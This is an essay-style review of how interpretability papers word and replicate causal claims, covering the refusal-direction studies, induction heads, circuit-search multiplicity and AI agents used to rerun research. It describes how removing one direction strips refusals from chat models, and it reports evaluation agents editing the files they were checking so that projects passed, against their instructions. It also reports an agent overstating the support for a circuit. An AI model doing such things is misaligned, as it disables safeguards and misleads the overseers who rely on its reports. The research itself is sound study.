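Geneticists can publish a weak linkage result as long as they call it suggestive, but interpretability researchers have no agreed terms for how strong their evidence is. One paper may report that a layer "encodes" a concept because a probe can detect it there, while another uses the same verb because removing the layer's output changed the model's answers. Two groups have audited published papers and proposed rules for matching the wording to the evidence. Their audits are weaker than they appear from the headline numbers, but the history of a famous claim about how chatbots refuse requests shows why the field needs a rule of this kind.

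### Three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, which Joshi and colleagues apply to neural networks. In their refusal example, h is an activation and y is whether the model refuses a request.

- **Association:** does h help to predict y? In symbols, is p(y | h) different from p(y)?
- **Intervention:** does y change when a researcher sets h to some new value h′? This compares p(y | do(h = h′)) with p(y), where "do" marks a value that the researcher imposed.
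- **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, which the model answered, would it have refused if h had been h′?

Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. A probe, for example, may read information that the model never uses.

The step from the second rung to the third is less obvious. If an intervention raises the number of refusals on 100 prompts from 40 to 60, it may have turned 20 answers into refusals, or it may have turned 30 answers into refusals and 10 refusals into answers. We can't tell from the average what the intervention did to a given prompt.

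Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without extra supervision. That seems too pessimistic for networks, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an intervention, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. The harder problem, which they also raise, is deciding what to hold fixed. For example, whether GPT-2 would have answered correctly without its name mover heads depends on whether the researcher lets the backup heads react to their removal.

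Even evidence from the right rung may fit several explanations, as it did for the tiny networks with dozens of working circuits. A claim therefore goes beyond its evidence if it belongs to a higher rung, or if it gives one explanation when the evidence fits several.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they averaged the activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

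r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests.

They computed this vector at every layer and several token positions, then kept the one that best switched refusal on and off on a validation set while changing other behaviour least.

One experiment removed the direction. If r̂ is r rescaled to length 1, ablation changes each activation x to

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂.

With x = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), for example, this leaves (0, 4). Before the ablation, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests, and afterward they refused far fewer. The other experiment added r at one layer, which made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked about the benefits of yoga, one model replied that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed scores on most tests of general ability, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model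 repeats common falsehoods.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". They were more cautious in their limitations section, where they called the paper an existence proof and said the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

The claim can be worded at four strengths, each of which needs different evidence.

| Strength | Wording | Evidence it needs |
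|---|---|---|
| Association | "Activations on harmful and harmless requests differ along this direction" | A difference on new prompts that is larger than a null baseline gives |
| Sufficiency | "Adding this direction is enough to make the model refuse" | Addition on new harmless prompts, compared with adding random directions of the same size |
| Necessity | "The model cannot refuse without this direction" | Removal on every kind of request that the model refuses, with no refusals left over |
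| Uniqueness | "This direction is the refusal mechanism" | A serious search for other directions that work, and a rule for when two directions count as the same |

Each wording also needs to specify which models and kinds of request it covers. The abstract of the 2024 paper specifies the 13 models, but the title refers to language models in general.

### What later work found

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal directions by training them instead of taking differences between averages. In models from three families, they found regions of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal, although some directions in the larger regions worked poorly.

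Wollschläger and colleagues also asked whether any of these directions were independent. Removing one direction often weakened another in later layers, even when the two were at right angles, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore used a stricter test, in which removing either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged throughout the network. They found several directions that came close to passing it and still affected refusal.

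These results are evidence against uniqueness but not against necessity, because a model may need several signals at once, as a petrol car needs both fuel and a working battery.

The evidence against necessity comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), which covered a wider range of requests. The researchers computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some refusals concerned hate speech or crime, while others concerned questions that were incomplete or treated the model as a person. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. After the researchers removed the direction for unsafe requests, the models still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

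Joad and colleagues also computed a direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds. In a pooled test, removing it eliminated 69.5 to 87.1 per cent of refusals, depending on the model, while removing the safety direction eliminated only 1.8 to 14.1 per cent. The lower range is hard to reconcile with their report that safety refusals collapse without the safety direction, since six of the 11 kinds concern safety or content rules. Still, the higher range supports a version of the original claim, that one direction can account for most refusals, although harmful requests alone may not be enough to find it.

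Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which had no effect on the refusal rate of their Qwen model. Most refusal rates were above 90 per cent at the strengths used in their main results, which leaves little room for differences between directions, but they report the same pattern at weaker settings.

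The sufficiency claim has held up well, the necessity claim holds at most for harmful requests, and the uniqueness claim has failed. A title such as "Removing one direction sharply reduces refusals of harmful requests in 13 chat models" would have needed no revision. The actual title is shorter and easier to remember, and later papers tend to repeat it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of chatbot safety across languages, says Arditi and colleagues "established" that a single direction mediates refusal, and describes the challenges to this claim only in the next paragraph.

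### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues estimated how often papers use stronger language than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026 and placed each claim on the ladder twice, once for the method and once for the wording. The gap is

gap = max(0, rung of the wording − rung of the method).

A probe result (rung 1) described with "encodes" (rung 3) has a gap of 2, and an activation patching result (rung 2) described as finding "the circuit" (rung 3) has a gap of 1. Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5 per cent had a gap (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 44 to 63 per cent). Most gaps were one rung. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

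Joshi and colleagues write "we annotated" in the main text, but according to their appendix, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model, extracted and coded the claims under human oversight. People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples, and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers. In that check, 84 per cent of the claims needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then recoded all 186 claims using the same instructions.

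The models agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for the rung assigned to the method and 0.56 for the rung assigned to the wording. The researchers had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance, so agreement on the wording, which matters most here, was too low. All seven models chose the same rung for the wording of only about a third of the claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 to 66 per cent depending on the model, and Opus 4.5 itself found a gap in 42 per cent when it worked from a fixed prompt. Even this agreement may overstate the method's reliability, because all the models have learned from much the same literature.

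The coding rules also raise the estimate. A claim that a layer "may encode" something counted the same as a claim that it does. The word "the" alone could create a gap, although "the circuit" often means the one the researchers found. Recoding 12 claims that depended on such rules lowered the rate to 47 per cent.

The word "encodes" is the most awkward problem, because Joshi and colleagues, who propose a common vocabulary, classify it inconsistently. Their instructions for coders put it on the third rung, but their checklist for other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as an association. They also cite the refusal paper as an example of purely associational evidence reported in causal language, although its central experiments were interventions.

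The audit shows that many published sentences can be read as claiming more than the experiments support. This doesn't mean the findings are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to use the audit that way. One paper in their calibration set had a gap between its wording and its experiments even though several groups had replicated its results.

### An audit of missing assumptions

Lin and Liu looked for a section that states the assumptions under which an experiment supports a causal claim. A causal claim based on activation patching assumes, among other things, that the chosen components cover all the relevant routes, that patching doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the score measures the behaviour of interest. A high faithfulness score isn't a direct test of any of these assumptions.

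In one audit, a single coder read ten papers chosen to cover the main methods, including those on the indirect-object circuit and on sparse features. None had a section on its assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None contained a test that met the audit's standard for falsifying its causal claim, although three had a partial one. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without distinguishing what the score measures from whether the claim is true, and another three used such a score with caveats.

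Two coders then examined 30 papers, using only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, and again found no dedicated section. An abstract would seldom reveal a section in the body of a paper, so this result was almost guaranteed. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all. Their raw agreement was 57 per cent, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.26. Lin and Liu interpret this disagreement as a sign that papers state assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear.

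The audit also contains factual errors. Lin and Liu say that Bricken and colleagues studied GPT-2, but the model was a one-layer transformer. They also criticize Wang and colleagues for not engaging with an objection that other researchers published a year after Wang's paper. The full-text reading of ten papers is therefore more useful evidence. It mainly shows that interpretability papers lack a heading familiar to economists, though six of the ten discussed some assumptions without it.

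### Two proposals

Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing verbs according to the experiment. Their coding instructions amount to a small dictionary.

| Rung | Typical methods | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probes, lists of texts that activate a feature | "predicts", "is decodable from", "is active on" |
| Intervention | Ablation, activation patching, steering | "affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
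| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity or uniqueness on specified inputs | "computes", "stores", "the mechanism" |

By this standard, "mediated" is acceptable in the title "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction", but "single" is a problem. Guidance that only defines verbs would not catch it. The checklist is more useful because it also covers the quantity measured, the alternatives not ruled out, the settings varied, and the models and tasks to which the claim applies.

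Lin and Liu borrow their proposal from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to state what must be true for their data to show it. Under their proposal, an interpretability paper would say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy behind it. It would list its assumptions in a numbered section, test or stress-test at least one, and explain how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Where a test isn't possible, the paper would say what finding would count against the assumption.

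For the refusal direction, the list might have looked like this:

1. Removing the direction disturbs little besides refusal.
2. No other direction controls refusal independently.
3. Requests from a few collections of harmful prompts represent refusal in general.

Arditi and colleagues tested the first assumption and reported the lower TruthfulQA scores. Their limitations section discusses untested models and the direction's meaning, but not the second or third assumption. Wollschläger's and Joad's groups later found those two to be false. Listing the assumptions wouldn't have settled either question in 2024, but it would have shown readers which results to wait for.

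### Induction heads and their grades

Researchers at Anthropic had already shown how to publish a bold claim without overstating it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, might account for most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to make use of what it has read earlier in a prompt. They measured it as

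in-context learning = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500,

since a model that uses the context well should predict later tokens better.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. It measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a context than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this measure rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed no such jump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform the same computation, the jump appeared there too. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For the largest models, the paper has no ablations and relies on correlations and on examples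 of heads that copied, translated or matched patterns.

The paper's argument begins with this table, which grades the evidence by model size and the strength of the claim.

| Induction heads contribute | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
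| Most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They graded most of their individual arguments in the same way, and said they hoped to establish a norm of reporting indirect evidence even when it was inconclusive. The "medium" grade is debatable for a claim about large models that rested on no ablations. The researchers also graded their own work, whereas ClinGen asks separate curators to score a claim. But the grades let a reader see exactly where the evidence is weaker.

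### Did the grades survive?

Later papers seldom repeat the grades, though some keep part of the caution. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* keeps the hedge that induction heads "may be critical" for in-context learning. Barez and colleagues limit the ablation result to the attention-only model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* says the heads appear crucial in large models too, but that the evidence there is mainly behavioural. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, call them "particularly important for in-context learning" without grading the evidence.

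Researchers have also understated the scope of the 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) describe it as a study of attention-only models with one to three layers, omitting the larger models, for which Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence more cautiously.

Yin and Steinhardt's own experiments are the most important test of the broader claim. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they instead measured how well a model picks up a task from ten examples in its prompt. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. At first, removing either kind did more damage than removing random heads. But heads that score highly as one kind also tend to score fairly highly as the other. When they removed induction heads but kept the top function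 vector heads, the damage in models above a billion parameters was about the same as from removing random heads. Removing function vector heads but keeping the top induction heads still did serious damage.

The result was reversed on the measure Olsson and colleagues used. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two papers therefore conflict much less than their summaries suggest. Olsson and colleagues explained that "in-context learning" has two meanings and that they were using the less popular one. Readers who took their conclusion to be about learning from examples drew a stronger lesson than the paper supported.

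*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) shows that finding and copying an earlier token can't be enough for some in-context tasks. A model that reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" should continue with "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt.

For tasks closer to copying, the causal evidence is now stronger and covers larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to chance on a task with artificial sequences, and severely impaired a third with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that induction heads mattered in small open models, but that removing the MLP in the same layer could do as much damage or more. In the smallest model, the in-context learning score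 fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the top induction head. The paper therefore claims that induction circuits are causally implicated in in-context learning, but explicitly does not claim that attention matters more than the MLP.

The upper row of the 2022 table has held up, but whether the lower row has depends on what "in-context learning" means. *Case Studies*, a website that grades published mechanistic claims, makes a similar distinction. It gives induction heads its second-highest grade, "triangulated", but for copying within a context, a narrower claim than in-context learning as a whole. It grades the indirect-object circuit and the localization of facts one level lower, as "causally suggestive", and SAE features as only "proposed".

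### Objections to stricter wording

Many researchers use causal verbs as shorthand. A paper can keep a verb such as "encodes" if it defines it once and describes the experiment in the abstract, for example by writing "a probe recovers tense from layer 6 with 90 per cent accuracy". Spelling out the meaning every time would be tedious, and other specialists may understand "encodes tense" to mean that a probe can read tense from the layer. But the disagreement among coders suggests that the shorthand isn't clear, and it can also mislead people outside the field, as "fear" did in LeDoux's field.

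A more worrying objection is that readers ignore caveats, however good they are. Olsson's table supports this, since at least one later abstract included "may be critical" but not the table. That is also a reason to put the limits in the main claim, where anyone quoting it has to delete them deliberately. A handful of citations can't prove a general pattern, but moving the scope into the title or the first sentence of the abstract takes almost no effort.

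Checklists can also give false assurance. Lin and Liu provide templates for authors to copy into their papers, and acknowledge that the result could become boilerplate. They want reviewers to tell real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones, but this is hard for reviewers who may not know the method well. If reviewers have time to enforce only one part of the proposal, it should be the requirement to test assumptions, because that is harder to satisfy with stock phrases than the requirement to list them.

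Neither proposal would stop anyone from publishing a weak result, though some may still fear that strict wording will discourage exploration, especially if cautious papers attract less attention. Lin and Liu exempt papers that describe their findings without causal language, and Joshi and colleagues say their checklist isn't meant to raise the standard for publication. Olsson and colleagues advanced one of the most ambitious hypotheses in the field while calling their evidence preliminary and indirect. Because Olsson and colleagues had defined their measure and identified the weakest part of their case, Yin and Steinhardt could test that part directly and explain why their own answer differed.

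## What should count as replicating a mechanistic claim?

Yin and Steinhardt tested the claim about induction heads with new models, a new measure and their own experiments, and got a different answer. Whether this is a failed replication depends on what "replication" means. Interpretability researchers use the word for at least four kinds of work, each of which removes a different doubt.

| Kind | What researchers do | Doubt it removes |
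|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Rerun the original code and data | The reported procedure may not give the reported numbers |
| Re-analysis | Study the same model and question with other defensible methods or settings | The result may depend on one team's choices |
| Replication | Have an independent team repeat the study with its own implementation | A coding error or an unreported step may have caused the result |
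| Generalization test | Try other prompts, training runs or models | The finding may hold only where the first team looked |

Different failures also mean different things. If nobody can reproduce a paper's numbers from its own code, readers can't tell what the paper found, but a finding that fails a generalization test may still be true of the original model.

The indirect-object circuit's faithfulness score of 87 per cent roughly passes reproduction but fails re-analysis. Nainani and colleagues obtained 89.5 per cent on the original kind of sentence, so the figure wasn't a fluke of one run. But when Miller and colleagues tried other ablations, the score ranged from below zero to well above 100 per cent. Rerunning the original code would not have revealed this, because that code always uses the same ablation.

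### Searching for one circuit in 15,840 ways

Miller and colleagues varied how a published circuit was tested, and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, also varied how the circuit was searched for. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same software would describe the circuit the same way. A regulator would need them to agree if a company filed the description as evidence.

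The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, and combined seven choices, with every option taken from a published implementation:

- the objective that the search uses to rank connections (seven options)
- what replaces an ablated activation (seven)
- which altered sentences supply the replacement (four, relevant to only five of the ablations)
- the metric for judging a circuit (four)
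- the threshold a circuit must reach on that metric (three)
- the version of the prompts (two)
- the random sample of prompts (five)

This gives 7 × (5 × 4 + 2) × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit reached the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program summarized in a short statement of which layers dominated (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale registered the analysis plan in advance and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome.

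The main measure is the flip rate, the chance that two specifications picked at random lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of specifications, n is the number that led to a particular statement, and the sum covers all the statements. If nine of ten analysts say "early" and one says "late", F is 1 − (9 × 8)/(10 × 9), or 0.20. If five say "early", four "late" and one "middle", F is 0.64.

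Mahale's flip rate, the share of pairs that disagreed, was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, which accounted for 41.1 per cent of the results, was that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and is distributed. The next most common, at 28.5 per cent, was that it depends mainly on late layers and is sparse.

### How much of the disagreement is real?

Much of the apparent contradiction between those two statements comes from the size of the circuits. Mahale counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. Of the 7,561 circuits, 2,492 had ten connections, while 2,067 had 10,000, nearly a third of the total. "Early" and "late" are hardly competing explanations when one describes most of the model's components and the other describes a handful.

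Mahale reports the flip rate with various choices held fixed, which makes it possible to separate the effect of size from the rest.

| Comparison | Pairs that disagreed |
|---|---|
| All results | 73.2% |
| Same search objective | 70.2% |
| Same ablation | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Statement names only the layers | 57.3% |
| Statement names only the layers, circuits of equal size | 27.1% |
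| As above, but with randomly chosen circuits | 38.2% |

The 27.1 per cent figure is the fairest measure of disagreement about location, and it is still above the 20 per cent limit Mahale set in advance. It is an average, and disagreement varied widely with circuit size. Circuits of 5,000 or more connections always led to the same statement, but at each smaller size, between 34 and 58 per cent of pairs disagreed. The search did do better than chance, since its circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size.

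Some of the circuits were also poor. The smallest were right only about 51 per cent of the time, little better than chance, and a careful analyst would have discarded them. They survived partly because almost all candidates passed on comprehensiveness, one of the four metrics, whereas 78 per cent of the candidates for sufficiency, another metric, failed. Comprehensiveness therefore accounted for 52 per cent of the final results instead of the planned 25 per cent.

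Unlike the maps of the 70 brain-imaging teams, Mahale's circuits already differed before the program turned them into statements. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. Differences in size also exaggerate this disagreement, because a circuit of ten connections can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1 per cent. But circuits of the same size also tended to make their mistakes on different prompts, which is hard to explain if they were all versions of one mechanism.

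Using the same ablation throughout only lowered the flip rate to 70.1 per cent. Differences between ablations therefore can't be the main explanation for the flips, even if different ablations measure different things, as Miller and colleagues argued, and their results needn't agree.

The study has one author and tests one small model on one task. Mahale planned a version for Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. All the searches used fast automated methods, which estimate the effect of patching each connection instead of patching it. Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by patching and then checked what many of them did. Someone who started afresh with standard software might well not find their circuit, but Mahale's results don't refute it.

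### A rule for stable evidence

Mahale proposes that a company should file a mechanistic claim only if enough defensible analyses agree on it:

largest share ≥ 1 − α,

where the largest share is the proportion of specifications behind the commonest statement, and α is the tolerated disagreement. With nine analysts out of ten in agreement, a claim would pass at α = 0.10. Mahale's own evidence, with a largest share of 41.1 per cent, fails even at α = 0.20, which requires 80 per cent.

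The company would have to list the choices a competent analyst could defend, cite a source for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. The rule is practical because a regulator wouldn't need to decide which method is correct, but a company could still leave out choices it expects to produce unfavorable results.

A claim can also be stable but uninformative. In Mahale's simulations, randomly chosen circuits with 1,000 or more connections touched every component of the network, so they all led to the same statement and would pass the rule perfectly. The rule therefore needs a null baseline, and it is better for rejecting claims than for supporting them.

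### New code, same method

Re-analysis can't rule out an error in software that every analyst shares, so another team has to write its own version. Several groups have written their own software for circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. The method replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP while using only a few features at a time. It then builds a graph of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer.

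In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit tracing tools for open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Goodfire wrote their own implementations. By August, the two groups had published a joint account with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, according to Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025).

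In that account, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the new implementations reproduced many of the original findings. For example, when Google's Gemma-2-2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas become active, followed by features that promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

This work replicates the method and tests whether its findings generalize. It doesn't replicate the original claims about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a larger, closed model. Some of the replicators had developed the method, so the replication wasn't fully independent.

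Comparing the results with those from other methods revealed more. Earlier researchers had found that some models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs for addition instead showed something like a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues think the transcoders may break up the helix, because their training preserves information but not its geometry. If so, many teams could replicate the lookup table with their own code and all be misled in the same way, and only re-analysis with a different method would show the problem.

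### AI agents that rerun the research

Peer reviewers seldom have time to run an author's code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, gave the job to AI agents. Their system, MechEvalAgent, is built on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and checks a project in three ways:

1. It compares the plan, code, results and conclusions to see whether they fit together.
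2. It reruns the code. An agent that hasn't seen the final report then repeats the study from the plan and code, and another agent compares the results.
3. It looks for the finding in a new model, in new data or on a related task, with up to three attempts to find a suitable case.

The team tried it on 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half repeating known results and half studying open questions. People had written the other ten, including Meng and colleagues' study of factual recall. More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 per cent failed at least one coherence check.

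These rates make the projects look worse than they were. If each of eight independent checks failed a quarter of the time, 90 per cent of projects would fail at least one. A check counted as failed if it failed in any of three runs, and many failures were minor, such as a missing software package or repeated code. Most of the projects were made by AI, so the rates are weak evidence about published research.

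Individual cases are better evidence that rerunning code is useful. One AI-made study reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms, but the rerun gave 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples and did not report this. In a human-written project on erasing concepts from models, the code for two reported sets of experiments was missing.

MechEvalAgent agreed with human judges on more than 80 per cent of checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems the judges found, plus 51 they had missed. Agents that could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed with the judges only about 45 per cent of the time. The judges averaged 2.2 hours per project. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for an AI-made project and about an hour for a human-written one.

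The comparison with human judges is limited, because all three judges helped write the paper and each project had only one judge. The agents also needed supervision. In early runs they sometimes edited the files they were checking to make a project pass, although their instructions forbade it. The team then restricted the agents' access and tracked changes to the files.

### When the agent already knows the answer

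One of the AI-made projects tried to rediscover the indirect-object circuit. The agent reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the expected mechanism, but the circuit it tested kept −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, so the circuit favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating the published conclusion from its training data.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) investigated this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and had it use patching and other standard experiments to work out what each component did. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, though no better than a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step.

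The researchers then asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experiments. It listed the heads by layer and number, with their roles. Its earlier work had given little sign of this knowledge. It hadn't said it recognised the task, most of its descriptions hadn't used the original paper's terms, and it had made mistakes. One description from the simpler system, also based on Claude, did use the paper's term "name mover", though.

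To find out whether the agent was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues replaced each result with

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

An agent that relied purely on memory would do equally well at any level of data corruption α. Accuracy fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so the agent must have used the evidence. It may have performed well on moderately corrupted data because it filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible.

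The published answer may also be incomplete. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head. Haklay's agent didn't consistently find that pattern, and in a check on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. The label might still be right for indirect-object sentences, but an agent scored on agreement with the literature would lose points for noticing the discrepancy.

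As a partial remedy, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They define the distance between heads as

distance = ½ (change after swapping where the heads look + change after swapping what they write),

and check whether heads with the same label are closer to each other than to the rest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groups in the GPT-2 indirect-object circuit scored 0.21, random groups −0.28, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The published roles therefore reflect something real about the heads, though the groups overlap. The test can't tell whether a group's description is correct, only whether its members are interchangeable.

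Shared benchmarks with known answers let researchers test a method without treating an earlier paper, which may be incomplete, as the truth. Neuronpedia lists one for sparse autoencoders, SynthSAEBench, whose designers built in 16,000 artificial features. But these benchmarks only test methods, and a method that recovers artificial features may still mislead people about a real model.

### Claims about closed models

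When a claim concerns a closed model, outsiders can only look for the same result in other models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude models could sometimes detect that a researcher had added a concept to their activations. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong post, reports no case that met Lindsey's strict definition, even after its author varied the strength of the added concept and the layer where it was added. It also cites Lederman and Mahowald, who found that large open models could detect that something was wrong but couldn't identify the concept.

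Despite the post's title, these are generalization tests. A negative result in Llama doesn't show whether Lindsey was right about Claude, and a positive one wouldn't have either.

Tests on open models can still change how people interpret a result. Lindsey had also told Claude to think, or not to think, about a concept while writing something unrelated. The concept was more strongly present in Claude's activations when it was told to think about it. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports the same effect in 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. An ability that appears in such small models probably doesn't require anything like self-awareness. The researchers suspect a simpler mechanism, in which attention marks the concepts mentioned in the instruction.

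Developers can help by building an open counterpart to a closed model. Anthropic did this for a model it had trained with a hidden objective, which teams of auditors then tried to uncover. Outsiders can study the open version in full, but they still have to trust Anthropic that it resembles the original. When many people rely on a claim about a closed model, it would be better for the developer to run an outside team's analysis plan, with all the settings fixed beforehand, and publish the results whatever they show.

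### Who does the work and who pays

A few organised replication efforts have begun. Second Look Research, which Lan and colleagues describe as an attempt to produce open replications in one place, ran a summer fellowship for replicating AI safety research. In one project, the fellows confirmed all three main claims of a paper about superposition and attacks on small classifiers. When a replication fails, the mistake may be the replicator's. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, written by a researcher founding a replication team, recommends rebuilding each study from the paper's description, contacting the original researchers if the replication fails, and publishing their comments if the two sides still disagree.

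The team's criteria for choosing papers include how much other research depends on the result, how far it shapes public discussion, and how likely it seems to fail. This is a sensible use of limited money, but it means the share of failures will not be an estimate of how many papers in the field are wrong.

Readers of the proposal asked whether AI companies already check important results privately, and whether influential claims attract scrutiny anyway. The founder replied that private checks don't help anyone outside the company, and that scrutiny often comes after others have built on a result. Three years passed between the original knowledge-neuron paper and the work of Niu and colleagues, which supports the point about late scrutiny.

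Most of the available money comes in small amounts. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, has awarded 77 quick grants totaling just over $50,000, an average of about $650, and some of them paid for replications. On LessWrong, *zroe1's Shortform* described a popular post whose main result turned out to be mostly false, and a reader offered $500 for a replication. Half was for a good-faith attempt and half was payable only if the result failed to replicate, which gives the replicator a reason to want a failure. The founder of the replication team prefers fellowships and salaries, partly because the computing for even a minimal replication can cost thousands of dollars.

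### Does cheap AI labour change the case?

When checking a claim took a specialist several days, researchers could reasonably teach and build on it before anyone had repeated the work. An agent can now rerun a typical project in about an hour, so the time required no longer justifies skipping reproduction. It hardly justifies skipping re-analysis either, at least for small models, because the same agent can try a dozen other settings. Before a claim enters a tutorial, a benchmark or an argument about safety, someone should have reproduced and re-analyzed it and published the results. Researchers can still publish claims that haven't passed these checks, as long as they call them preliminary.

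Independent replication is harder to automate because two copies of the same AI model may share blind spots and the same memory of the literature. If one copy writes a study and another repeats it, the second implementation removes less doubt than one written by people or a different model without seeing the original code. For the best-known claims, I would want the replication done by a human team that understands the method and takes responsibility for the result.

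Using AI agents for research also produces more claims to check. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, agents devised training methods and scored them by how much of a performance gap they closed. The best method, developed on chat tasks, closed 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding. The second-best closed 75 per cent in mathematics but made coding worse. An agent that can try hundreds of ideas will usually find one that looks good on the data it was given, so tests on new data matter more as agents try more ideas. The same applies to circuits, so anyone who uses an agent to search for one should specify the analysis in advance or publish every run.

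## How should a weakened claim be corrected in public?

People who rely on a published claim need to hear when a re-analysis weakens it. Journals issue corrections for papers that contain errors and retractions for papers that should no longer be used, but most weakened claims in interpretability fit neither category. For example, Meng and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2 XL are still sound, and later work undermined only the conclusion that a particular layer stores a particular fact. Few journals or websites have a routine way to announce such a change, and evidence from psychology suggests that most people who cite a weakened finding keep citing it as they did before.

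### Five kinds of correction

| Correction | What has changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Erratum | The text, a figure or a calculation contained a mistake, which may leave the main result intact | A programming error affected one diagram in the 2021 paper on transformer circuits |
| Narrowing of scope | The finding holds for fewer models, inputs or conditions than the paper implied | The refusal direction is necessary for refusing harmful requests at most |
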